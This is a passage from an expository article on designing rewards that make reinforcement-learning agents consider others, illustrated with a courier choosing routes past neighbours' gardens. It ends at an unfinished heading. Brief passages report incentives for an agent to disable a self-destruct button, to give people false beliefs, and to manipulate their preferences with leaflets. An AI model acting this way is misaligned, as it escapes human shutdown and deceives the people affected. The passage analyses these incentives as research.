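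Suppose that no policy is best for both the courier and its neighbours. If the designer adds a reward term that is guaranteed to leave the courier's best policies unchanged, those policies still fall short of what would be best for the neighbours. Making a potential-based term a hundred times larger doesn't change this, because the larger amounts still cancel. If the term instead leads the courier to a policy that is best for the neighbours, it has changed the courier's best policy, and the courier gives up some of its own return.

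Some methods called "shaping" do change which policies are best. Wu and Lin (2018) proposed one such method, ethics shaping, in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wanted to spare designers the work of listing every ethical rule, so they used records of people going about ordinary activities, assuming that most people behave ethically most of the time. From these records, the method estimates how likely a person is to take each action in each state.

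It then compares these probabilities with the agent's own. If the agent is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, it gets a penalty. If it is less likely than people to take an action that they nearly always take, it gets a bonus for taking it. The size of the penalty or bonus is a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, multiplied by a weight the designer sets. In all other cases the added reward is zero.

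This reward depends on the action and on how people behave, so it is not a difference between the potentials of two states and need not cancel along a path. In one of Wu and Lin's simulations, a car on a busy road could pick up elderly people with dementia who were trapped in the traffic, but its original reward covered only avoiding collisions and driving straight. With ethics shaping, the car rescued many more people but earned slightly less of its original reward, because it had to change lanes to reach them. We would expect such a loss when the added term resolves a real conflict between objectives.

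In a similar simulation, the car had to avoid injured cats. With ethics shaping it hit far fewer, and neither its original reward nor its number of collisions changed significantly. All the human behaviour in these experiments was simulated, and Wu and Lin built the ethical rules into it. The results therefore show that the method can pass such rules on to an agent, but not that it could find them in records of real people. With real records, the method might also penalise harmless things that people rarely do.

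### Ties, unfinished learning and games

An other-regarding reward can break ties without reducing the agent's own reward, as it did with the courier's two equally quick bridges. There were many more ties in another of Wu and Lin's simulations, in which a robot had to cross a 10-by-10 grid to fetch some milk. Its original reward counted only the number of steps, and there were 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long. Sixteen babies lay in the room, and the robot was supposed to comfort the five that were crying and avoid running over the others. Ethics shaping made it better at both without much effect on how quickly it learned the task.

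A designer can keep such a reward small enough that it only breaks ties. Any longer route across this grid takes at least two extra steps, for which the robot loses 2 points. Suppose the robot gains b points for each crying baby it comforts and loses b for each quiet one it runs over, with each baby counting once. The totals from babies on two routes can differ by at most 16b, so if b is below 0.125, a longer route can never beat a shortest one (ignoring discounting). Potential-based shaping cannot break ties because it preserves the whole order of policies, ties included. ADOPS also prevents tie-breaking, because it makes all the policies that are best for the task tie again.

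The guarantee is also of little use for agents that stop learning before they reach the optimum. In the experiment with the car in the valley, the hint to move right did not change the best policy, but after 100 episodes the learner given that hint needed about 290 steps, compared with 185 for the learner with no shaping. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) points out that a useful hint may make no difference if its scale is too small, and may distract the learner from the task if its scale is too large.

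With other-regarding rewards, potential-based shaping can either help the agent or mislead the designer. If a courier has never tried the footbridge, a high potential near it might lead the courier to a route that is better for everyone. The shaping is useful here because the shared optimum already exists and the courier only has to find it. But if the bridge is closed, a low potential for gardens may keep the courier out of them only at first. The penalty for entering a garden comes immediately, and the courier needs more experience to learn that it gets the points back when it leaves. A designer who stopped the test early might think the conflict was solved, even though the courier would return to the gardens with further training.

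Shaping can make more of a lasting difference in games with several agents. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. If the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem in which shaping adds the same constant to all its returns, so its best responses stay the same. But Devlin and Kudenko also found in experiments that shaping could change which joint behaviour the agents ended up with, because it affected what they tried while learning.

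For example, suppose two couriers can meet at a gate to carry a heavy parcel together, which earns them 4 points each. Either can instead deliver a small parcel alone for 2 points, and a courier who waits at the gate alone gets nothing. Meeting at the gate and working separately are both equilibria. A high potential at the gate may bring the couriers there often enough for them to discover the better equilibrium, after which neither has a reason to leave. A badly chosen potential could instead steer them towards working alone.

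Now suppose that a courier who leaves the other waiting can deliver both small parcels and earn 5 points. Each courier does better working alone, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to work alone, even though both would earn more by meeting at the gate. Potential-based shaping can't make meeting an equilibrium. To do that, the designer has to change what the couriers actually earn, for instance by giving each a share of the other's reward.

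## What an other-regarding reward can measure

A designer who wants to give the courier a share of the neighbours' reward has to decide what that reward measures, because the courier will behave differently depending on the choice. It could measure how well the neighbours can expect to do, how much worse off the courier has made them, or how much they are still able to do.

### Others' expected return

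Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider an agent that does its task and leaves an environment that others then use. The agent doesn't know who they will be or what they will want, but it has a list of possible value functions and a probability for each. A value function V gives the return that somebody can expect from each state. It might represent one later user, one guess about what a later user wants, or a group of later users taken together.

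The agent collects its own reward while it works. When it finishes in a state s′, it also gets γ × α × F(s′), where α is its caring coefficient for others and F is one of these measures:

| Measure | F(s′) | What the agent gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Σ P(V) × V(s′) | Any improvement for anyone |
| Worst case | Lowest V(s′) | Improving the lowest value on the list |
| Decrease-only | Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Avoiding or making up for losses |

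Here P(V) is the probability of a value function V, and s₀ is the agent's starting state. The worst-case measure covers every value function with nonzero probability, so it guards against rare disasters. However, a single far-fetched value function can then determine what the agent does. A variant uses the expected return of whoever would be worst off, which is a simple fairness rule.

In one example, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each loses a point for every step it takes. The first agent decides where to leave the doll, with α set to 10. Under the expected measure, it moves the doll closer to most of the others. Under the worst-case measure, it chooses the spot best for the agent furthest away. Under the decrease-only measure, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

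Their main experiments took place in a grid where agents build boxes. To build one, an agent needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. In one version, two agents worked at the same time. The second followed a fixed routine, and the first learned from its own reward plus α times the second agent's reward at every step.

| Weight α on the second agent | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
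|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With the lowest weights, the first agent left with the key and the second could never finish. The first agent lost only 1 point by returning the key and saved the second 90, so a very small weight was enough to make it do so. Above a weight of 1, the first agent waited for the second to use the key before making its own box. This moved 8 points from the first agent to the second and left their combined total unchanged.

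When the agent gets the added reward only at the end, it may also have a reason never to finish. If others can expect a negative return, the agent can delay a negative added reward by carrying on. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that its best policy will still finish if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and at least one policy always finishes. Under these conditions, the agent's total reward would fall without limit if it carried on forever.

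### Helping and not harming

The doll that stayed where it was shows how avoiding harm can differ from helping, and the courier's three old routes show how much depends on the baseline. A decrease-only term counts the neighbours' return only up to the baseline. The last three columns give the amount it counts if the designer takes the baseline from a previous courier who used the shortcut, the lane or the detour.

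| Route | Own return | Neighbours' return | Baseline 0 (shortcut) | Baseline 4.5 (lane) | Baseline 10 (detour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane | 7 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Detour | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 10 |

A decrease-only term protects whatever treatment people had before, good or bad. If the previous courier took the lane, the new courier also takes it at any weight above two-thirds. No weight will make it take the detour, which lowers its own reward by 3 compared with the lane and earns it nothing extra. If the previous courier trampled the gardens every day, the term is zero for every route and the new courier tramples them too.

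Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that even then, the agent's best policy might cause harm and do just enough good to make up for it. For example, suppose the courier can take the shortcut and then leave a box of vegetables, which lowers its reward by 2 and is worth 4.5 to the neighbours. It ends up with 8, compared with 7 for the lane, and the neighbours' total is at the baseline either way. If one value function covers the whole street, the vegetables can even go to somebody whose garden was never in danger. A separate value function for each neighbour prevents that trade, because a gain above one neighbour's baseline no longer cancels another's loss.

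### The ability to do future tasks

The designer may not know enough about other people to write down any value functions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, measure what the agent itself could still do afterwards. If it breaks a vase, it can no longer do any later job that needs the vase. They treat every possible state as the goal of a possible future task. When the agent finishes, it gets

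β × average of γⁿ over all goals

where n is the number of steps it would need to reach a goal from where it is, and β is the weight on future tasks. Nearby goals therefore count for more, and an unreachable goal counts as 0. At earlier steps the agent gets 1 − γ times this amount, since the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends there.

An older approach rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. This fails when the task itself is irreversible. A robot that has to break eggs for an omelette loses the whole reward when it breaks the first one, so the reward then gives it no reason to avoid further irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

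Future-task rewards have a different fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call an interference incentive. If a diner is about to eat some sushi, the agent will soon be unable to do any task that involves the sushi, so it gains by taking the sushi away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a deterministic environment, each goal then counts for the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ, where m is the number of steps the agent would need from that do-nothing state. They prove that this removes the interference incentive in such environments.

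This is another decrease-only measure, with a different baseline. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compare the final state with the initial one. If a drought withers the gardens while the courier is at work, that comparison penalizes the courier unless it stops to water them. A do-nothing baseline avoids this penalty because the gardens would have withered anyway.

Krakovna and colleagues tested their method in small grids. In one, the agent could take sushi off a conveyor belt. In others, it could break a vase or push boxes into places where it could never move them again. The figures are the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

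| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Returning to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, do-nothing baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Only the version with the baseline avoided both problems everywhere, and it did so less reliably when a neural network had to estimate the values. Some earlier methods reset the baseline at each step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door to go to the shop, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. Once the door is open, the baseline under those methods includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and shut the door. Running the baseline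 from the start of the task avoids this.

The measure's main weakness as an other-regarding reward is that it depends on the agent's own abilities. A courier that can climb fences loses nothing by leaving a gate locked, even if an elderly neighbour can no longer get through. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, which can use the value functions of agents with different abilities.

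### Human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure what people can do, without trying to find out what they want. For each goal g that a person might have, the robot estimates V(g), the probability that the person would reach g if they were trying to. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)²

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, can reach each of the four outcomes with probability ½, so X = 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the robot for making people's options reliable.

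The robot also models how people act, including their mistakes, and this affects how many options it offers. Let β now stand for how reliably someone picks the option they want. The best menu then has about e^β − 1 options, or 19 for β = 3, because the person's mistakes with a longer menu reduce its value by more than the extra options add.

In the experiment, a robot shared a small grid with a simulated human who was stuck behind a locked door. The human wanted to reach a particular square, but the robot did not know which one and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the measure can lead a robot to help someone without knowing their goal, at least where one obstacle blocks many goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026)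 derives a similar measure from a list of axioms and leaves further testing to a companion paper.

The measure counts a trampled garden as a goal a neighbour might have, just like an intact one. The courier still has a reason to spare gardens, because a neighbour with an intact garden can keep it or dig it up, while one whose garden is beyond repair has no such choice. But litter that takes a minute to pick up hardly reduces anyone's options, so the courier has little reason not to drop it, however much the neighbours hate it.

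The designer's choice of whose power to include also matters. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used an older measure called empowerment, the amount of information a person's actions carry about what happens next. They trained assistants in grid environments to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander was present. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of generated layouts, depending on conditions.

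Heitzig and Potham include everyone in their robot's reward. At each step the reward falls as the sum of 1/X over all people rises, so the robot gains most by helping whoever has the least power. Suppose two people have two options each, for a sum of 1. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so no number of extra options for the other can make up for the loss. With three people, however, gains to two can outweigh a loss to the third. If all three start with two options, the sum is 1.5. If the robot then cuts one person to a single option and gives the other two five each, the sum falls to 1.4 and the robot's reward rises. The 2026 paper has a setting that protects a person's last choice against gains to larger groups, but for any fixed setting, gains to a large enough group can still outweigh the loss of that choice.

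A reward for human power can also lead the robot to protect itself. People would lose the robot's help for good if it were destroyed, so Heitzig and Potham expect it to disable a self-destruct button unless it thinks people are very unlikely to press the button.

### Unknown rewards without a common scale

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent already has its list of value functions and leave open how to get a realistic one. Watching people can help, but it reveals only how they rank their options, because someone whose rewards were all ten times larger would make the same choices.

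The size of others' rewards still affects what the agent does. In another example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, three agents walk to an exit and lose a point per step. One of them has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. When the acting agent gives the gardener a weight of 1, it walks round the garden. At a weight of 10, it takes a 50-point penalty to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way as well. Multiplying all the gardener's rewards by ten would have the same effect as the higher weight. A designer would need a separate correction for each person, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that the right values may be hard to find.

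Economists often score each person's outcomes from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then add up the scores. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, lists several papers that derive this rule from axioms. The rule removes the arbitrary units but makes the rewards depend on which outcomes the designer includes. Suppose Ann's only two outcomes are an intact garden and a trampled one, 1 unit apart. If the designer adds a house fire 99 units worse than the trampled garden, the garden counts for a hundredth as much as before.

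Heitzig and Potham avoid personal scales by using probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 for everyone, so nobody can dominate the total by having enormous rewards. But a person's measured power still depends on how the goals are listed. Someone who can reach only the four corners of a room has 2 bits of power if each corner counts as a separate goal, but none if the whole room counts as one goal. For a similar reason, Heitzig and Potham advise against using single states as goals, since the results would change as the robot's model of the world became more detailed.

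### Changing what satisfies people

An agent that gains from other people's satisfaction can also gain by changing what satisfies them. Suppose the courier spends 1 unit on leaflets praising wild, trampled gardens, and the neighbours come to rate the shortcut at 10. The shortcut now scores (9, 10) and the detour (4, 10), so the shortcut wins at every weight. The two rewards no longer seem to conflict, as when the town built the footbridge, but the leaflets did this by changing what the neighbours wanted, while the footbridge gave them what they already wanted.

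*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most alignment methods wrongly assume that people's preferences are fixed and can therefore reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. It compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

The courier example shows why this is hard to avoid. If the designer judges every outcome by the neighbours' original preferences, the courier gains nothing from the leaflets. But if the neighbours later give up gardening of their own accord, the courier will keep making detours for flowerbeds that no longer matter to them. If the designer uses the later preferences instead, the courier gains from handing out the leaflets. A ban on all influence might stop the courier from telling people about a new footbridge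 they would like.

A reward for human power avoids part of the problem, because it does not depend on what people want. The leaflets don't restore anyone's options, so the courier gains nothing from them. But the measure does depend on how people act, which depends on what they believe. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to coordinate badly. They suggest a penalty for the gap between what people expect others to do and what others do. Their 2026 paper also proposes a middle course, in which the robot learns about people's actual goals and gives more weight to the likely ones. This would make the robot more helpful to particular people, but would presumably bring back some of the incentive to change their goals.

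### Counting the same reward more than once

Other people may care about one another too. Suppose three agents each have an intrinsic reward r, which covers only what happens to them, and a satisfaction u, which includes concern for the satisfaction of the other two:

u_i = r_i + λ(u_j + u_k)

It looks as if each agent gives the others a weight of λ. To find the real weight, let S be the sum of the three satisfactions and R the sum of the three intrinsic rewards. Since u_j + u_k = S − u_i,

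(1 + λ)u_i = r_i + λS

Adding up the three equations gives (1 + λ)S = R + 3λS, so S = R/(1 − 2λ). Substituting this back gives

u_i = [(1 − λ)r_i + λ(r_j + r_k)] / [(1 + λ)(1 − 2λ)]

The denominator is the same for all three rewards, so another agent's reward has a weight of λ/(1 − λ) relative to the agent's own. At λ = 0.25, u_i = 1.2r_i + 0.4(r_j + r_k), and the relative weight is 1/3 instead of 1/4. The weight is higher because the first agent counts the second's reward directly and again through the third agent, who also cares about the second. As λ approaches ½, the totals grow without limit, and at ½ the formula is undefined.

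If each agent counts only the others' intrinsic rewards, the equation becomes

u_i = r_i + λ(r_j + r_k)

and the relative weight is λ, as the designer intended.

When everyone cares equally, the designer could also correct the error by choosing a smaller λ (0.2 gives a relative weight of 1/4). Unequal concern is harder to correct for. Suppose the courier gives Ann's and Ben's satisfaction a weight of 0.25 each, and Ann cares about Ben's reward as much as her own while Ben cares only about himself. Ben's reward then has a weight of 0.5 and Ann's has 0.25, so Ann's generosity reduces her influence relative to Ben's. If Ann instead disliked Ben and gave his reward a weight of −1 in her satisfaction, the courier would give his reward a total weight of zero.

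Mori recounts that the economist Paul Milgrom objected to this kind of double counting in 1993. Mori reaches a similar conclusion from a principle of individual sovereignty, meaning that when a choice affects only one person's outcome, society should rank the options as that person does. Mori proves that if society also has consistent preferences over risks, and nobody minds how their own luck is correlated with other people's, then society must maximise a weighted sum of purely self-regarding utilities. Roughly, this is because each person's outcome can affect the total only through that person's own view of it.

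Concern for others can still set the weights. Mori proposes that the ratio between two people's weights should be the geometric mean of the ratios each group member would use. If the three members of a group would weight Ben's reward at 1, 2 and 4 times Ann's, Ben's reward gets twice the weight of Ann's.

If the total leaves out people's concern for each other, an agent can reject something that everyone wants. Suppose Ann and Ben would each give up 2 units so that a sick neighbour could gain 3, because each values her gain as much as their own. All three want this to happen, but their intrinsic rewards would fall by 1 in total, so a courier that weights them equally would refuse to help. Mori accepts that society may sometimes overrule a unanimous preference in this way, and says that anyone who wants concern for others to count for more can take the theorem as an argument against such a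 strong form of sovereignty.

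## Choosing when the objectives conflict

The courier will often have no footbridge, however the designer measures the neighbours' welfare. None of the three old routes is best for both the courier and the neighbours, so the designer has to decide what the courier should give up and for whose sake. Designers usually do this with a weighted sum, but a weighted sum can never select some compromises.

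### Why no weight selects the lane

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every objective and better for at least one. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. These policies form the Pareto front. The courier's old routes, with returns of (10, 0), (7, 4.5) and (4, 10), are all on this front.

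A route can be on the Pareto front without being the best choice at any weight. If the courier puts weight w on the neighbours' return, the shortcut scores 10, the lane 7 + 4.5w and the detour 4 + 10w. The lane beats the shortcut only if w is above 0.67 and beats the detour only if w is below 0.55, so it is never the best route. As w rises past 0.6, where the shortcut and the detour tie, the courier switches directly from the shortcut to the detour, and the neighbours' return jumps from 0 to 10.

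We can see why by plotting the courier's return along one axis and the neighbours' along the other. Each weight sets the slope of a line. If we slide that line outwards, the last route it touches is the best one at that weight. The line joining the shortcut to the detour passes through (7, 5), and the lane lies just inside it, so a sliding line always passes the lane before it reaches its last route. Researchers in this field call the outcomes that are best for some positive weights the *convex hull*. If the lane were worth 5.5 to the neighbours, it would lie outside the line joining the shortcut to the detour and would be the best route at any weight between 0.55 and 0.67.

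This is a problem for designers who tune the weight by trial and error, raising it until the harm seems acceptable. The courier will either trample the gardens every day or go all the way round the block, however finely the designers adjust w. A designer who wants the detour only needs a high enough weight, and ethical embedding finds one that guarantees this kind of result.

If the courier flips a coin each morning to choose between the shortcut and the detour, the returns average (7, 5). This mixture dominates the lane, which is then no longer Pareto optimal. Qiu and colleagues prove that if an agent can randomise, the policies that are best for some set of positive weights are exactly the Pareto optimal ones. If it can't randomise, weighted sums can miss some Pareto optimal policies. Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) proves a similar result for an agent that makes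 a single random choice at the start and sticks to it.

At w = 0.6, the shortcut, the detour and every mixture of the two score 10, so a courier trained at that weight might trample the gardens every day, half the time or never. At any other weight, it always takes the shortcut or always takes the detour. The coin flip ties for best at w = 0.6, but no weight makes the courier choose it over the alternatives, so the result is of limited use to a designer.

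Qiu and colleagues recommend a different rule, Tchebycheff scalarisation, partly for this reason. It measures how far each objective falls short of the best return it could reach on its own, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. On the old routes, the best return is 10 for each side. The shortcut leaves shortfalls of 0 and 10, the lane 3 and 5.5, and the detour 6 and 0. With equal weights, the rule selects the lane, because its larger shortfall is 5.5, compared with 10 for the shortcut and 6 for the detour.

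That works if the courier has to commit to one route, but Qiu and colleagues' learning algorithms apply only to agents that can randomise, and the researchers leave fixed policies as an open problem. A courier that can randomise does better under the same rule by taking the shortcut on 37.5 per cent of days and the detour on the rest, which leaves both sides an average of 3.75 short. Even so, that mixture may not be a better choice than the lane.

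### Averages and single runs

Suppose each route always brings exactly the returns in the table. A courier that flips a coin beats the lane on average but not on any particular day, because each trip brings either (10, 0) or (4, 10), and neither dominates the lane's (7, 4.5). The average is better only in that good days make up for bad ones.

A designer with a rule u for scoring a pair of returns therefore has to decide when to apply it. Let G be the pair of totals from one *episode*, which is a complete run of the agent, such as one delivery trip. The designer can average over episodes first and then apply the rule:

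u(E[G])

or score each episode on its own totals and then average the scores:

E[u(G)]

The second formula is the per-episode criterion. With a weighted sum, the two formulas always give the same result, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With other rules, such as maximising the smaller of the two returns, they can lead to different behaviour.

| Policy | Average returns | Smaller of the averages | Average of the smaller return |
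|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane | 7, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Detour | 4, 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Shortcut on 37.5% of days, detour on the rest | 6.25, 6.25 | 6.25 | 2.5 |

The mixture is clearly best if the designer averages the results across days before judging them. If the designer judges each day separately, it does worse than the lane or the detour, because every trip goes badly for one side or the other.

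The right criterion depends on the kind of harm. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) gives the example of a power budget, where averages are appropriate because using less power today offsets using too much yesterday. Killing an animal is different, because sparing another one tomorrow does not bring it back. If the courier only makes noise, the neighbours may be happy to trade a loud morning for a quiet one. They are unlikely to accept a similar trade if a single crossing kills a tree, or if the bad days always fall on the same household.

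### Thresholds, penalties and loss aversion

A designer can avoid weights by ranking the objectives. Under a strict priority rule, the courier does as well as it can for the neighbours and uses its own return only to break ties. It always takes the detour, even if another route would be much faster and only slightly worse for the neighbours.

A threshold rule is milder. The courier must first reach a stated level for the neighbours, and then maximises its own return. With a threshold of 4, the lane and the detour both qualify, and the courier takes the lane. Any threshold above 0 and up to 4.5 gives the same result, so this rule can select the lane as a compromise, which no weight could do.

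The drawback is that the outcome depends on where the designer sets the threshold. At a threshold of 4.6, the courier gives up another 3 units of its own return because the lane falls 0.1 short. Above the threshold, further gains to the neighbours don't affect the courier's choice. If the town opened another lane worth (6.9, 9), the courier would ignore it and keep the 0.1 for itself. Thresholds can also stall learning. While an agent is still trying actions at random, every way of doing its task may risk breaking the limit. Doing nothing then gets the best score, so the agent may stop working until it explores less.

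Another option is to set a limit on average. The designer asks for the highest return to the courier, subject to an average of at least 4.5 for the neighbours. Learning algorithms often enforce such a constraint with an adaptive penalty, known as a Lagrangian method. If λ is the penalty for each violation, a typical update is

λ ← λ + η × (average violations − limit)

where η is a small step size and λ never goes below zero. The penalty rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls when it has room to spare. The designer can then state the limit in units that mean something, such as trampled flowerbeds per week, and leave the algorithm to find the weight. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes constraints as a more direct way to specify behaviour, though Roy also concludes that no single method suits every application.

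A limit on the average still allows bad days for the neighbours. The courier's best policy under this constraint is to take the shortcut on 55 per cent of days and the detour on the rest. This averages (7.3, 4.5), which meets the limit and beats the lane by 0.3, but the neighbours get nothing on the shortcut days. The adaptive weight on the neighbours will stay around 0.6, because the courier takes the shortcut when the weight is below that, which raises it, and the detour when the weight is above, which lowers it. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment could end up with a courier that always takes the shortcut or always takes the detour.

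Loss-averse rules have no fixed limit. They count losses more heavily than gains, so a large loss for one side is hard to make up for with gains to the other. One such rule, SFELLA (split-function exponential-log loss aversion), transforms each return x as follows and adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Under SFELLA, gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for exponentially more. To use it, the designer has to say where losses begin. Suppose the courier needs a return of 6 to cover its costs and the neighbours put up with anything above 4. The table gives each side's gain or loss, followed by the SFELLA score. In the last column, the designer has measured every return in units ten times as large.

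| Route | Courier's gain or loss | Neighbours' gain or loss | SFELLA score | Score in larger units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 4 | −4 | −52.0 | −0.16 |
| Lane | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| Detour | −2 | 6 | −4.4 | 0.25 |

The lane wins in the original units because it is the only route on which nobody loses. In larger units the detour wins, even though the outcomes for the courier and the neighbours are the same. Larger units make the numbers smaller, and the curve is almost straight near zero, so the result is close to that of a weighted sum. Changing everyone's units together doesn't affect which option a weighted sum favours, but here it can reverse the choice. The designer therefore has to choose a scale and a zero point instead of a weight.

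SFELLA's designers compared it with a threshold rule in four small grid worlds. In a task about carrying breakable bottles, the SFELLA agent did better during learning because it got useful feedback on both objectives from the start, but both agents eventually reached the same level. The threshold rule did better in a box-pushing task. These results favour a smooth rule like SFELLA where mistakes during learning are harmful, although the threshold rule had an advantage because its threshold was already tuned to the tasks.

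### A test in a survival game

Singh and colleagues compared weighted sums, constraints and a per-episode threshold rule in Craftax, a survival game where an agent explores randomly generated levels, gathers resources and makes progressively better tools. They set up three dilemmas, each meant to reward the agent for doing something wrong.

| Dilemma | Temptation | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
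| No Killing | Cows, bats and snails are easy food | Killing one of them |
| Sustainability | Wood is valuable | Each unit of wood beyond eight in an episode |
| Proportional Force | Hunting monsters clears the area | Killing a monster that was more than five tiles away |

An agent that spares the animals in No Killing can still eat, because it can grow plants.

They trained agents in four ways:

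- **Fixed penalty.** The agent lost 10 points per violation. In some versions the episode also ended, either at the first violation or at the fourth.
- **Weighted sum.** The researchers multiplied the penalty by one of five weights, from 0.1 to 10.
- **Adaptive penalty.** The penalty rose or fell to keep violations at or below an average of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 per episode.
- **Per-episode rule.** The agent's score in the game counted only while the episode stayed within a budget of violations.

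The per-episode rule used a smooth version of a threshold. With a budget of k violations, an episode with v violations is worth

game score / (1 + e^(−12(k + 0.5 − v))) − c × v

where c is a charge for each violation, which was 1 in the versions with a budget of at least one. With a budget of one, an episode that scores 34 with one killing is worth 32.9, and one that scores 34 with two killings is worth −1.9.

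An ordinary learner needs a reward at every step, so Singh and colleagues gave the agent the change in this value since the previous step. As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel, but here the value of the final totals remains, and the agent learns to maximise it. An agent with 20 points and one killing loses about 21 points if it kills again. The loss is much smaller for a first killing, so the agent also has to see its running totals.

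The study used 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds for every setting. Singh and colleagues then tested all the agents in the same version of the game, which counted every violation but did not penalise it or end the episode. They collected about 2,400 complete episodes per setting.

With no ethical penalty, the agent scored 37.1 on average and killed an animal in 95 per cent of No Killing episodes. Nearly eliminating violations lowered the average score to about 31 or 32 with every method. At other settings, too, the methods gave much the same trade-off between average score and average violations. Singh and colleagues expected this. Because both figures are averages, weighted sums can already reach the best available trade-offs, and the per-episode rule could not improve on them.

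The table compares three No Killing agents that had similar scores but differed in their worst episodes. Its last column gives the average number of killings in the worst tenth of each agent's episodes.

| Method | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing | Killings in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode rule, budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Adaptive penalty, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
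| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent used its allowance in roughly half its episodes, killing one animal, but it almost never killed two. This did not measurably lower its average score. It scored 2.9 points below the unconstrained agent, and the agent with the adaptive penalty scored 2.7 below, well within the margin of error.

The gap between 1.04 and 2.20 probably overstates the case against weighted sums. The weighted-sum agent killed at nearly twice the per-episode agent's average rate, so we would expect its worst episodes to be worse as well. Singh and colleagues call the comparison generous to the weighted sum because that agent scored higher, but in this game a higher score goes with more killing. A fairer comparison is with a weighted-sum agent that had a heavier penalty, which scored only 32.9 and still averaged 1.18 killings in its worst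 tenth of episodes. The per-episode rule therefore seems to control bad episodes better, though by a much smaller margin.

The adaptive penalty also came close in No Killing. In Sustainability it did far worse, averaging 3.73 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, against 1.14 for the per-episode rule. It exceeded one violation in 55 per cent of episodes, against 10 per cent for the per-episode rule. However, one training run in Sustainability collapsed, and the penalty per violation was so close to the value of the extra wood that the per-episode agent had little reason to use its budget.

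The per-episode agent's advantage might have come from seeing its running totals, which the other agents could not see, so Singh and colleagues gave weighted-sum agents the same information. One of them scored 32.5 and averaged 1.12 killings in its worst tenth of episodes, about the same as an ordinary weighted-sum agent, so the information alone made little difference. Most of the benefit of killing came from the first animal. When the researchers raised the budget from one killing to two and then four, the score did not improve (34.2, 34.0 and 33.2), and average killings in the worst tenth of episodes rose (1.04, 1.50 and 2.10).

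Another control replaced the per-episode rule with a small neural network trained to imitate it from examples of better and worse episodes. The network worked about as well as the rule when the examples included plenty of violations. In Proportional Force, no example had more than one violation, and the network rated an episode with three violations above an episode with one. The agent lost about 1.5 points and was no safer. A designer who learns a rule from records of good behaviour could run into the same problem, because the records contain little information about how bad the bad cases are.

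Proportional Force posed little dilemma, since even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked from a distance. The definition of a violation was also crude, because it was based on distance and ignored whether the monster was shooting at the agent. Intermediate values cancel exactly only without discounting, and the discount factor of 0.99 used in training shifted scores by up to 3 or 4 points. The study used only one game and three seeds per setting, so its evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

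### Is one number enough?

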